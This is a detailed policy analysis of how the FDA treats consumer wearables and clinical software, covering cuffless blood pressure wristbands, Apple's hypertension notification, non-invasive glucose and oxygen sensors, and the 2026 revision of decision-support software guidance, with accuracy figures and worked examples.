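SGI Europe, a trade publication, calls the closeout a precedent and concludes that "the test is now intent and interface, not the measurement itself". That is a reasonable guess about what the FDA will tolerate, but the letter gives other companies no assurance about their own products.

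Those companies still don't know what kind of gauge they can use. The guidance allows them to display "ranges" and forbids "diagnostic thresholds", but, as Karow points out, it does not mention color coding. WHOOP's mention of adjusted boundaries suggests it kept some kind of dial, so the FDA may have objected mainly to where the colors changed. A gauge centered on the user's own baseline would probably be safer than one based on clinical cutoffs, but neither FDA document confirms this.

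## Apple's and Aktiia's FDA-cleared blood pressure features

While WHOOP was refusing to seek clearance for its blood pressure feature, two other companies got clearance for products with the same kind of optical sensor. The FDA cleared a wristband and cuff from the Swiss company Aktiia on 2 July 2025, twelve days before it sent WHOOP the warning letter. On 11 September it cleared Apple Watch software that notifies people who may have hypertension.

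### How a wristband estimates blood pressure

A cuff measures blood pressure directly by pressing on the artery in the arm, but an optical sensor can't measure it directly. Aktiia's wristband, like WHOOP's, records the pulse with light. Software then estimates blood pressure from the timing and shape of the pulse wave, as *Aktiia's Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitor Accuracy (2026)* explains. This works because higher pressure stretches and stiffens the artery walls, which changes how the pulse travels.

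Two people with the same blood pressure can have quite different pulse waves, so most of these devices need a cuff reading as a starting point. *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025), a summary of an American Heart Association statement, explains that the output is often a change relative to that calibration. For example, if the cuff reading was 130 mmHg (millimeters of mercury) and the pulse wave now suggests a rise of 6, the app shows 136. If the cuff reading was 10 mmHg too low, later estimates will be too low as well.

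The estimates drift because the pulse wave also changes for reasons unrelated to blood pressure. *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results* contrasts this problem with a cuff's direct measurement. Movement, posture and sensor position can all affect the signal. For example, the pressure in the wrist falls by about 8 mmHg when the wrist is 10 cm above the heart. Over longer periods, the relationship between a person's pulse wave and blood pressure can also change, and a new cuff reading corrects for that.

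### What the FDA cleared for Aktiia

Aktiia's cleared product, the G0, displays systolic and diastolic pressure and pulse rate. The clearance documents, which the regulatory firm Innolitics reproduces, limit it to spot checks at home by adults aged 22 to 59. Customers can buy it without a prescription but must recalibrate it with the cuff every 24 hours. That leaves little time for the readings to drift, but it also means the user already has a cuff reading each day.

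Aktiia tested the band on seated, relaxed people, against readings taken with a cuff and stethoscope. In its summary, Aktiia reports that the band met ISO 81060-2, an international standard for cuffs, but omits the average error and the spread of errors, so buyers can't learn from the summary what blood pressure results the FDA accepted. Aktiia gives more detail about pulse rate, which it tested on 85 people with 1,273 readings.

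Figures are available from studies of earlier Aktiia wristbands. Most of those below come from Aktiia's own account of its research. The home-cuff comparison comes from *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* (Unlu, Cannon and colleagues, 2025), which had an Aktiia co-author.

| Test of an earlier Aktiia system | People | Average systolic difference, mmHg | Standard deviation, mmHg |
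|---|---|---|---|
| Seated, over four weeks | 91 enrolled | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Ages 65 to 85, all body positions | 35 | −0.3 | 10.0 |
| Daytime averages against home cuffs | 25 | 4.9 | 11.3 |
| Night-time averages against a 24-hour cuff monitor | 51 | 12.5 | 14.4 |

The average difference can be close to zero even when individual readings are far off, because high and low errors cancel out. The standard deviation measures the spread of the errors. If they follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 7.8 means that about one reading in three is off by more than 8 mmHg, and one in twenty by more than 15. Hypertension starts at a systolic pressure of 130, only 10 mmHg above the top of the normal range.

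The rows aren't strictly comparable. For instance, the home-cuff readings were taken at different times from the wristband's, so some of that spread reflects real changes in blood pressure. But the seated test gave the best combination of average and spread, and it most resembles the test the FDA accepted.

### Why the cuff standard is not enough

ISO 81060-2 requires at least 85 participants with three readings each, according to *Beyond the Cuff*. The average error must be within 5 mmHg and the standard deviation no more than 8 mmHg. Aktiia's earlier band narrowly met these limits in the seated test. *Aktiia Bracelet*, an entry in Medaval's directory of blood pressure monitors, records that the band failed when people were lying down or standing.

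This is a reasonable standard for a cuff, but it is too easy for a device that starts from a cuff reading. As with WHOOP's feature, a wristband could do well just by repeating that reading. Cohen and Brady note that most validation is done immediately after calibration, in controlled conditions. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* raises the same doubt about the standards used to clear the G0 and an earlier optical device from Biobeat.

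The European Society of Hypertension has written a tougher protocol for cuffless devices, which includes tests after changes in posture, after exercise and after treatment, and a check of whether the calibration remains stable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for continuous monitors in 2022 and is preparing another, ISO 81060-7, for cuffless devices that take intermittent readings.

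That new standard may not settle the matter. In *Letter to the Editor*, Alpert, Sola (a co-founder of Aktiia) and Friedman expect it to follow the same principles as the existing cuff standards, with adaptations. They point out that four decades of laboratory protocols have brought tens of millions of useful monitors to market. But most of that experience comes from devices that measure pressure directly. A cuff that is accurate in the laboratory will probably be accurate at home if the user sits properly, but a wristband that is accurate at rest may still miss the changes in blood pressure that people bought it to track.

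### Tests of other consumer devices

*Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* compared the CART BP Pro ring with a 24-hour cuff monitor, using the European protocol's test of waking and sleeping blood pressure. It found acceptable agreement, but the ring was only moderately good at identifying people whose blood pressure falls normally at night.

Independent evidence on Aktiia is limited. In a 2023 study listed by Medaval, Tan and colleagues concluded that the band did not accurately track the night-time fall in blood pressure and seemed unable to track the effect of medication. A 2025 study compared the band with a 24-hour monitor, but the journal retracted it in January 2026.

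*Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2026 review, found that no consumer cuffless device had completed all the applicable validation protocols across diverse groups. That is a demanding test because it includes pregnant women, older people and people with atrial fibrillation, but a wrong reading could matter a great deal for them.

The American Heart Association is cautious about cuffless devices. Cohen and Brady describe the devices' accuracy and clinical usefulness as uncertain and their potential advantages as "theoretical", and they advise clinicians to check whether even FDA-cleared devices have been validated. A European Society of Cardiology statement, *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Parati, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026), calls the technology promising.

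### Apple's hypertension notification

Apple avoided much of the calibration problem by not giving users a blood pressure reading. Its software looks for signs of high blood pressure over a month and, if it finds them, notifies the user of possible hypertension. The FDA cleared it for adults aged 22 and over who have no hypertension diagnosis and are not pregnant.

According to Apple's validation paper (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of the pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer is awake and sitting still. A deep-learning model, trained on unlabeled recordings from more than 86,000 people, extracts features from the signal. Simpler models, trained with home cuff readings from more than 9,800 people, turn those features into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and sends a notification if the average passes a threshold.

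For the main trial, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a hypertension diagnosis. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure twice a day with an ordinary upper-arm monitor. Of the participants, 1,863 provided enough usable data, and 585 of those had hypertension, which Apple defined as an average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic.

The software notified 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It sent no notification to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. It notified 53.7% of people with stage 2 hypertension (at least 135 systolic or 85 diastolic on a home monitor), compared with 29.6% of those with stage 1.

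Apple chose a threshold that favored specificity. A lower one would have found more people with hypertension but also caused more false alarms. Of the 99 false alarms in the trial, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but below the cutoff for hypertension, and Apple reasonably argues that they may benefit from a warning too.

The summary published with the FDA's clearance letter (FDA, 2025) shows how flexible the 510(k) comparison can be. Apple chose to compare its software with Viz HCM, prescription software that examines electrocardiograms for a disease of the heart muscle. Both programs use machine learning to look for signs of one heart or circulatory condition and refer people for further tests, but Viz HCM is unrelated to blood pressure. The evidence that Apple's software works came from its own trial.

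The clearance also covers a plan for future changes. Apple does not need a new submission to retrain the model or revise the rule for sending notifications, as long as it follows the plan and testing shows that the new version is no worse than the original.

### What happens to 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 eligible people use the feature for a month and, as in Apple's trial, 31.4% of them have undiagnosed hypertension. That makes 314 people with hypertension and 686 without. The software notifies 41.2% of the 314, or 129 people, and misses the other 185. It also wrongly notifies 7.7% of the 686, or 53 people.

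So 182 people get a notification, and about 71% of them have hypertension. Among the 818 who hear nothing, about 23% have it.

The proportion depends heavily on who is wearing the watch. *University of Utah Health's New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability (2026)* reports on an analysis in the medical journal JAMA, which used a national survey to estimate how many eligible adults have hypertension without knowing it. The share was 14% among people under 30 and 45% among those aged 60 and over. Applying Apple's overall rates to those groups gives:

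| Per 1,000 users | Rightly notified | Wrongly notified | Missed | Rightly not notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 (14% have hypertension) | 58 | 66 | 82 | 794 |
| Apple's trial (31.4%) | 129 | 53 | 185 | 633 |
| 60 and over (45%) | 185 | 42 | 265 | 508 |

For users under 30, a hypertension notification is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. For users over 60, it is right about four times out of five, but not getting one is little reassurance, since about a third of users that age who get no notification have hypertension.

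These figures are approximate because the software performs differently across age groups. After adjusting for other differences, Apple found that people under 60 with hypertension were about 31% less likely to get a notification than older people with the condition. The table therefore probably overstates how many younger people with hypertension get a notification. Older users probably get more notifications than the table shows, both correct and false.

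False alarms also accumulate with repeated evaluations. Apple followed a separate group over two years, with six 30-day evaluations, and specificity fell to 86.4%. At that rate, 93 of the 686 people without hypertension would eventually get a false notification, rather than 53. The software would presumably also detect hypertension in some of the people it missed at first, but Apple does not report how many in its summary.

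### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

A false alarm from the Apple Watch is fairly easy to resolve. The notification encourages users to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and consult a doctor, according to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Most people without hypertension will lose some time and may worry. But the United States has an estimated 30 million Apple Watch users, so even a small share of false alarms could send many healthy people to their doctors.

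A missed case does harm when someone skips a routine blood pressure check because the watch gave no warning, which is what the JAMA researchers worry about. Guidelines recommend a check every year from age 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without additional risk factors. Someone who never checks his blood pressure is no worse off if the watch misses his hypertension, and he has a 41% chance of a useful warning if he has the condition.

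Apple's feature seems worth having, as long as people keep getting their blood pressure checked. About half of adults with hypertension worldwide don't know they have it. Medical Economics (2025) reported that Apple expected to identify more than a million undiagnosed cases within a year of release. But nobody has yet shown how many users will act on a warning, or how many will assume they're healthy because they didn't get one.

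A wristband that displays blood pressure readings carries a greater risk of false reassurance than Apple's feature. Apple's users get no message saying that their blood pressure is normal, and the labeling states that the absence of an alert does not rule out hypertension. A wristband user who already takes medication might decide that he needs less of it after a falsely low reading, or more after a falsely high one, so doctors should confirm readings with a cuff before changing treatment.

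### Why a company would still seek clearance

Apple could not have sold its hypertension notification under the January 2026 wellness policy, because the policy forbids naming a disease. A company that meets the policy's conditions can display a blood pressure figure without FDA review, but it needs clearance to tell the user that the same signal suggests hypertension. The warning is arguably more useful than the figure, and only the warning has error rates that the public can look up.

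Aktiia's case shows that the incentive to seek clearance has weakened for products that display numbers. When the FDA cleared the G0 in 2025, Aktiia said the device would reach the US market in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech. In July 2026 the company instead launched Hilo Core, which pairs an FDA-cleared cuff with an uncleared wristband sold as a wellness product. Chief executive Stefan Petzinger told MediaPost that FDA approval "wasn't a prerequisite" for the launch.

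The FDA cleared the G0 for spot checks, whereas Hilo Core, the wellness product, collects up to 35 readings a day, including overnight, according to *HLTH's Hilo Launches Blood Pressure Monitoring System in the U.S (2026)*. Aktiia's earlier system agreed least with a cuff monitor at night. However, Aktiia keeps the two kinds of reading separate in the app and tells users not to base diagnosis or medication on the band's readings.

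Hilo's promotion is less careful. In Medical Device Developments' *Hilo introduces blood pressure monitoring system in US*, a Hilo medical adviser says the product makes it easier for people with hypertension to "understand and manage" their condition. The wellness policy rules out claims about managing a disease, so the FDA could treat this statement as evidence of a medical purpose.

Those who still favor clearance argue that being able to make medical claims justifies seeking it. Petzinger told MediaPost that Hilo included a cleared cuff because "credibility matters", and that the company was investing in the same level of validation for the band. Hilo eventually wants a regulated medical platform, according to Draper's *Hilo By Aktiia Raises $19M to Speed Up US Expansion* (2026). WHOOP, which recently won its dispute, hired a former FDA adviser as chief medical officer and is pursuing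 medical clearance, according to Fitt Insider's *WHOOP Preps Medical Push* (2026). A cleared product can be marketed openly to people with hypertension, who have the strongest reason to buy one, and is more likely to win over doctors and insurers.

Applications for clearance have not stopped, but it is too early to tell whether they will decline. The FDA (2026) cleared a fingertip blood pressure monitor from Biozen in May, but Biozen had applied in September 2025, before the wellness route opened. The route may affect when companies apply more than whether they apply. A company can now sell a wristband first and use the revenue to pay for clinical trials, and if the wristband sells well enough without trials, the company has less reason to hurry.

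## Wearables that estimate glucose, oxygen and blood chemistry

Besides blood pressure, the January 2026 wellness policy can cover estimates of oxygen saturation and blood glucose. One FDA example also includes electrolytes, lactate and hemoglobin, which are normally measured from a blood sample. A product that reports any of these must meet the six sensor conditions that apply to WHOOP's wristband and pass an older test of whether it is low-risk.

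### The low-risk test

The test overlaps with the first two sensor conditions, but it applies to every wellness product, with or without a sensor. A product falls outside the policy if it is invasive (it pierces the skin or a mucous membrane), is implanted, or needs specific regulatory controls to be safe.

Tanning lamps fail the low-risk test because ultraviolet light can cause skin cancer, and a product that stimulates the nerves to improve memory fails because of the risks of electrical stimulation. A product that coaches athletes using lactic acid levels fails for two reasons if it needs blood from a vein, because the needle pierces the skin and could transmit an infection.

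These dangers all come from what the product does to the body. A wrong reading is another kind of danger, and the FDA gives it little weight here. In an example about an app that records workouts, the agency acknowledges "risks (such as inaccuracy)" but finds the technology safe as long as the maker doesn't mention disease. That is reasonable for a workout log but harder to defend for a number that someone might use to decide on treatment.

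The FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates "products of the same type". "Type" presumably depends on what a product is for as well as what it measures, because the FDA regulates oximeters but accepts one for hikers. A broader reading would exclude most of the sensors in the policy, since the FDA also regulates glucose meters and blood pressure monitors. Under the narrower reading, the question adds little, because a company that has settled on a wellness purpose can nearly always say that its product is of a different type.

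### Hikers, dieters and athletes

Example 5 in the guidance is a portable product that monitors pulse rate, oxygen saturation (the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen) or both during exercise and hiking. The FDA considers the product low-risk and, unlike in the blood pressure example, doesn't mention validation. The general condition on values that "mimic those used clinically" seems to apply anyway, since clinicians use the same percentage. A manufacturer could still cite the example to argue that the condition doesn't apply.

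The wearable in Example 8 estimates blood glucose with microneedles so that users can learn how their bodies respond to certain foods. Its maker tells people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts learning about these responses as a wellness purpose, provided the glucose values are valid, but the device does not qualify as a wellness product because its microneedles pierce the outer layer of the skin.

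Products of this kind have gone through FDA review. In September 2025 the agency authorized Biolinq Shine, a glucose sensor for people with type 2 diabetes who don't use insulin, according to HCPLive's *FDA Grants De Novo Classification to Needle-Free Glucose Monitor* (2025). "Needle-free" means that the user doesn't need a needle to insert the sensor. A month earlier, Signos announced FDA clearance for a glucose monitoring system for weight management, according to the clinical reference site epocrates. Weight management is on the FDA's list of wellness purposes.

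Example 9 is a non-invasive wearable for elite athletes that monitors electrolyte balance, lactate and hemoglobin. It passes if its values are validated, its labeling limits it to fitness, and a disclaimer rules out diagnostic use. The FDA describes it as displaying "values from cleared devices or ranges from the wearable's optical sensor", which suggests that the sensor itself should give only ranges, though the agency doesn't state this as a rule.

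The policy can therefore cover an athlete's lactate reading from an optical sensor but not one from a needle. This distinction makes sense for preventing infections, but it favors the technology that is less likely to be accurate. Microneedles reach fluid that contains glucose, whereas an optical sensor has to infer the level through the skin. If the maker of the Example 8 product replaced the microneedles with an optical sensor, the product would pass the low-risk test, but its readings would probably get worse. The main remaining safeguard would be validation, for which the FDA has set no accuracy threshold.

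The technology for Example 9 is also immature. The review *Mid-infrared wearable biosensing for metabolic syndrome* describes a three-year European project to build a wearable that uses a type of spectrometer traditionally found only in laboratories to measure glucose, lactate and two other substances.

### The 2024 warning about glucose watches

In *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (21 February 2024), the FDA told the public not to buy or use any watch or ring marketed as measuring blood glucose without piercing the skin. Dozens of companies were making such devices, none of which the FDA had authorized. The warning does not apply to watches that only display readings from an authorized sensor under the skin.

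The FDA kept the warning on its website after issuing the January 2026 guidance, with no note withdrawing or qualifying it. So the agency tells consumers to avoid all such products but tells companies it may treat some as general wellness products. These positions are compatible, because the FDA can decline to regulate a product and still advise people not to buy it. The guidance also promises companies very little. It says only that the FDA "may consider" a glucose estimate to be wellness, and the one glucose product among its examples doesn't qualify. But the FDA has not explained how it would treat a ring with validated glucose values.

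The FDA appears not to have authorized any non-invasive glucose sensor by late 2026. Budhraja (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Non-Invasive Glucose Monitoring* on the blog of the health-data company Sahha, that the agency had neither cleared nor approved one. The glucose monitors the FDA announced that summer, Dexcom's Stelo for children and the Libre Duo, which also measures ketones, both use a sensor under the skin. Huawei already sells watches that monitor blood pressure, but that November it launched a separate glucose monitor in China to go with its watches, according to Mehta (2026), in *After BP monitoring smartwatches, HUAWEI reveals its first continuous glucose monitor*.

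Google has avoided the problem by not displaying glucose. In August 2026 it announced Insulin Resistance Trends, which uses wearable data to estimate monthly changes in how well the body responds to insulin. Google's announcement, *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026), tells users not to rely on the feature for managing diabetes or changing their insulin.

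Google may still be close to the limits of the wellness policy, which rules out references to "clinical conditions". Its product manager Francis Ho told Bloomberg that untreated insulin resistance can "evolve into these more serious conditions" (Kelly, 2026, *Google’s Wearables Will Track Insulin Resistance in Category First*). Budhraja notes that Google has published no accuracy figures for the finished product. In the underlying research, a model using only wearable and demographic data detected 60% of people with insulin resistance and wrongly flagged 20% of those without it.

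### How accurate non-invasive glucose sensors are

Researchers usually report a glucose sensor's average error as a percentage of the true value. Manufacturers report 8% or 9% for the established sensors that go under the skin, but Budhraja cites an independent comparison that found 8.9% for one and 13.6% for another.

Similar figures exist for a few non-invasive devices. Consultant360's *Noninvasive Glucose Monitor Demonstrates Accuracy in Patients With Diabetes* gives 8.8% for a device that uses visible light, and Know Labs reported 11.1% in controlled conditions in 2024. Neither figure comes from long-term use in daily life.

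*Real-World Evaluation of a Near-Infrared Spectroscopy–based Noninvasive Glucose Monitoring Device* (Amuedo, Enríquez Macías and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test, conducted in Seville, of GLUCUBE, a device that shines near-infrared light through a finger. People with type 2 diabetes used it at home four times a day for three weeks and took a fingerstick test after each reading. After ten readings to calibrate the device for each person, the main analysis covered 2,616 pairs of readings from 48 people. The average error was about 16%, and 70% of readings were within 20% of the fingerstick value (or within 20 mg/dL, milligrams per deciliter, when glucose was below 100). When glucose was above 180 mg/dL, only half were that close.

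The main analysis left out eight pairs of readings in which the fingerstick showed low glucose, between 60 and 69 mg/dL. In five of them, GLUCUBE showed a normal or high value. Three of the eight pairs came from the calibration period, and eight are too few to estimate an error rate, but missing low glucose is the kind of error that matters most. Company staff helped analyze the data. GLUCUBE has since received the CE mark and is on sale in Europe, though its approved use excludes guiding insulin doses.

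Evidence for the sensors already in most watches is weaker. In *Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation*, Ramesh, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published AI models that estimate glucose from the optical pulse signal and tested them on data from more than 4,600 surgical patients. In many earlier studies, researchers had cut recordings into short pieces and randomly assigned the pieces to training or testing, so a model could score well by matching test pieces to recordings used in its training.

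Tested that way, the best of the five models explained 60% of the variation in glucose. On patients it had never seen, it did slightly worse than a program that predicts the average glucose level for everyone. The other four explained 5% of the variation at most. An earlier recording from the same patient didn't reliably help either. The patients were under anesthesia, and the researchers had to reconstruct the models from written descriptions, so the original versions might do somewhat better.

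Ramesh and colleagues also found a problem with the Clarke error grid, a common way to judge glucose readings by the harm they could cause. Its zones run from A (accurate) and B (acceptable) to E (likely to lead to the wrong treatment). About 97% of the readings from the program that gave everyone the average fell in zones A and B, because most people's glucose is usually close to average. A company could therefore get an impressive result with a useless sensor, and the FDA's guidance does not rule out using the grid for validation.

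Some encouraging error-grid results are hard to interpret. *Noninvasive Interstitial Glucose Estimation Using Wearables and Machine Learning* (Schmelter, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared wristband estimates with a sensor under the skin in 74 people over two weeks, with diet advice as the eventual aim. It reported 98.3% of readings in zones A and B of the error grid, and a typical error of 21 mg/dL with a research wristband and 23 mg/dL with a Fitbit. In a smaller dataset that Ramesh and colleagues used, always guessing the average would have given an error of about 19 mg/dL. The groups differ, so this doesn't prove that the wristbands did no better than guessing, but the error grid can't show whether they did.

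An average can also hide larger errors in the people who most need a correct reading. *A Flexible Wearable Glucose Sensor for Noninvasive Diabetes Screening* reported an average error of 15% across 135 people, but 26% when fasting glucose was 126 mg/dL or more, the threshold for diagnosing diabetes. Every reading was in zone A or B of the error grid.

### Oxygen readings on darker skin

Pulse oximeters are a much more mature technology. They estimate blood oxygen by comparing how the blood absorbs two wavelengths of light, since hemoglobin absorbs light differently when it carries oxygen. But they tend to read too high on darker skin.

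Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID patients at home. They checked 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients against blood samples, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on race. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin.

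Even a small error can matter because many patients are close to the cutoffs that determine whether they get help. The researchers counted how often an oximeter showed more than 94% when the true figure was 92% or less. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases on lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on darker skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

These patients were on ventilators, so the rates may not apply to healthy hikers. But hikers at high altitude are among the few healthy people whose blood oxygen may fall a lot, and a falsely high reading could encourage them to keep climbing.

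In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter testing for medical oximeters, with at least 150 participants across a range of skin tones. MedTech Dive reports that the proposal excludes wellness oximeters, including many sold in pharmacies and online. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still describes the proposal as a draft. Clearance has not guaranteed good testing either. According to Sleep Review, a study in JAMA found that only 25% of oximeter clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color.

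### When a wrong glucose figure is dangerous

People who take insulin often base their dose on their current glucose level. Suppose a woman aims for 120 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40. Her watch shows 200, so she takes two units. If her glucose was really 140, the two units lower it to 60, which is hypoglycemia (low blood glucose). In its 2024 warning, the FDA said that too much insulin, or too much of certain diabetes pills, can lead to confusion, coma or death within hours.

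The watch in this example reads 43% too high. In the Seville study, about one GLUCUBE reading in eighteen was too high or too low by more than 40% (or 40 mg/dL at lower levels). Someone who checked four times a day would get a reading that bad every four or five days.

A healthy person who is curious about how meals affect his glucose faces much less danger, because his body adjusts its own insulin whatever the watch shows. He may worry or give up rice for no reason. A TechRadar reviewer without diabetes found the readings from a conventional glucose monitor "easy to obsess over". The more serious risk is to someone with undiagnosed diabetes, who may put off a blood test because his watch shows normal glucose.

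### Whether a label keeps people with diabetes away

The FDA relies on labels to separate these two groups. In Example 8, the product's purpose legally counts as wellness partly because the label tells people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. This is true even if they ignore the instruction.

Some people will obey a label that tells them not to use the product. Those who inject insulin generally have a proper meter and know that a wrong dose is dangerous. But people with diabetes also have the most reason to want a glucose reading without a needle, and a shop that sells a ring doesn't need to ask about a buyer's health. Many people with prediabetes don't know they have it, so they won't know that the label applies to them. In the WHOOP case, the FDA argued that customers were using the blood pressure feature to monitor hypertension despite the disclaimers.

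The Seville study doesn't settle the question. About a third of its participants took insulin, but the researchers required them to base treatment decisions on fingerstick readings. Without that supervision, a GLUCUBE owner who takes insulin would have to ignore the number on his phone each time he chose a dose.

The FDA also relies on labels for products it regulates. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Stelo, which people can buy without a prescription, for anyone aged two or older who doesn't use insulin. An insulin user could easily buy one. But the agency has reviewed Stelo's accuracy, and its maker, Dexcom, must report serious injuries. A wellness ring doesn't need that review and its maker doesn't have to report injuries, so a buyer with diabetes depends much more on the label.

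Two design features that the FDA's wellness policy does not require could offer better protection. An app could ask during setup whether the user takes insulin and, if so, hide glucose readings. It could also show everyone a broad range instead of a number, which would make it harder to calculate an insulin dose.

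## Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation

In January 2026, the FDA also revised its guidance on decision-support software for clinicians. The main change concerns software that gives a doctor one answer, such as one drug, one diagnosis or one risk score. Under the 2022 version, the FDA generally treated such software as a medical device. It still does, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other Cures Act criteria.

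### Why the FDA wanted a list

The third Cures Act criterion calls for "recommendations." In its 2022 guidance, the FDA accepted a list of options, ranked or not, as recommendations, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." It counted risk scores and messages that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as specific outputs.

The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. At an FDA webinar in October 2022, Jessica Paulsen, a division director at the agency, said that a clinician who sees a single output is more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information. The FDA concluded that such software directs the doctor instead of supporting her.

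The worry is reasonable, but the FDA offered little evidence that single outputs make the problem worse. It cited only a 2004 aerospace conference paper about decisions under time pressure. A list is also a weak remedy. A hurried doctor can take the top item on a ranked list as easily as a single answer, and a company could satisfy the FDA by adding options that no doctor would choose. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when the software finds one outcome by far the most likely.

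### What changed in 2026

In the new guidance, the FDA maintains that a specific output fails the third criterion, so it still considers software covered by its promise of enforcement discretion to be a device.

Some summaries are unclear on this point. Arnold & Porter lists several of the FDA's examples as software that "may satisfy Criterion 3", but in their March 2026 webinar slides, Faruq and Deoras describe each as meeting every criterion except the third.

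Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revision incremental, which is a fair description of the FDA's legal position, but the practical change is larger. The 2022 guidance had 34 examples of software that was a device, and nine of them failed only the third criterion. None of the 32 examples in the 2026 guidance fails only that one. The FDA dropped two of the nine and kept the other seven as devices, adding that they also fail the fourth criterion, on independent review, because they support urgent decisions.

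One of the dropped examples was software that identified patients who might be addicted to opioids, and the FDA has not explained how it would treat that software now. The other was software that picked a specific chemotherapy drug based on a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results. A similar program now appears among the FDA's examples of software that is not a device. It tells a clinician that a patient is in the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug, according to the drug's label. The agency may see this as matching a patient to a label, not choosing a treatment, but the doctor could see the name of the same drug either way.

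### One antibiotic and four criteria

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with a chest infection. Her software recommends one FDA-approved antibiotic for her to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This closely follows one of the FDA's examples, and it fares as follows against the four criteria:

1. The software must not analyze images, signals or patterns. It uses only facts from the patient's history, so it passes.
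2. It must work with medical information. Doctors routinely use these facts to choose an antibiotic, so it passes.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a clinician. It advises a doctor about treatment, but it names a single drug, so on the FDA's reading it fails.
4. It must let the doctor review the basis for its advice. The FDA's example assumes that it does. The software could, for instance, show which facts it used, point out any that were missing, and identify the treatment guideline and studies behind the recommendation. The doctor must also have time to read this.

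The software fails only the third criterion. If no other antibiotic would be appropriate, the FDA leaves it alone.

Now suppose the software also analyzes spectroscopy data, which records how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose the bacterial infection. Faruq and Deoras confirm that this version fails the first criterion because it interprets a signal. The FDA's promise covers only software that meets all the other criteria, so the company is back under FDA oversight, even if the software recommends the same antibiotic to the same patient.

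The company could probably avoid this by leaving the spectroscopy to a laboratory. The FDA generally counts a test result as medical information if the laboratory uses the test in line with its labeling. So if an authorized test identified the bacteria, the software could read the result from the patient's record. This distinction is sensible because a doctor can judge what a named bacterium means for treatment but usually can't check a spectrum herself.

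The table compares four versions of the software, assuming that the doctor can review the basis for the advice in each case.

| Version of the antibiotic software | Criteria it fails | Is it a device? | Does the FDA enforce device requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists several suitable antibiotics | None | No | No |
| Recommends the only suitable antibiotic | Third | Yes | No |
| Recommends one of several suitable antibiotics | Third | Yes | Yes, on a strict reading |
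| Recommends one antibiotic and analyzes spectroscopy data | First and third | Yes | Yes |

### Five more examples

The FDA gives six other examples of single-output software that it will leave alone. One drafts summaries for radiology reports. The table lists the other five and the changes that would bring each back under oversight. All five already fail the third criterion, so the last column lists only additional failures.

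| What the FDA leaves alone | A change that ends this | Further criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the risk of future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Adding genetic variants with no established relevance | First and second |
| Recommending a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and patient preferences | Analyzing brain scans | First |
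| Suggesting one diagnosis, from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, when the alternatives are "highly improbable" | Establishing a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | First |
| Assigning a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon | Doing the same for acute back pain after an injury | Fourth |
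| Estimating the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Fourth |

The lung-transplant software would also lose its protection if it used images, genomic data or other sources that are not well accepted for the purpose. The cardiovascular software would lose its protection if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

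All these changes involve either the software's inputs or the urgency of the decision. The FDA gives no example of single-recommendation software losing its protection because a second option would also have been appropriate, even though the protection applies only when there is one appropriate option.

### What counts as medical information

The FDA also loosened its reading of the second criterion, which requires software to work with medical information. In 2022 it counted only the patient information that clinicians normally share with each other or with patients when making a decision. Gonzalez and Newberger write that this "raised eyebrows" because it was not at all clear what clinicians normally share. The 2022 reading could also have excluded useful facts that doctors seldom discuss, such as a laboratory marker for a rare disease.

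Under the 2026 text, whether information qualifies no longer depends only on whether clinicians commonly discuss it. It can qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to the patient's care and clinicians can understand it in context. The FDA's examples of such sources include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks.

This is an improvement for companies, because looking up published evidence is easier than proving what doctors talk about. But the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The agency counts peer-reviewed literature but also expects the knowledge to be "widely recognized and accepted", which the findings of a single new study rarely are. Covington notes that the agency does not address novel data sources or emerging evidence. If a company's software finds a new predictor of heart disease in hospital records, the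 finding may be correct but not qualify until other researchers accept it.

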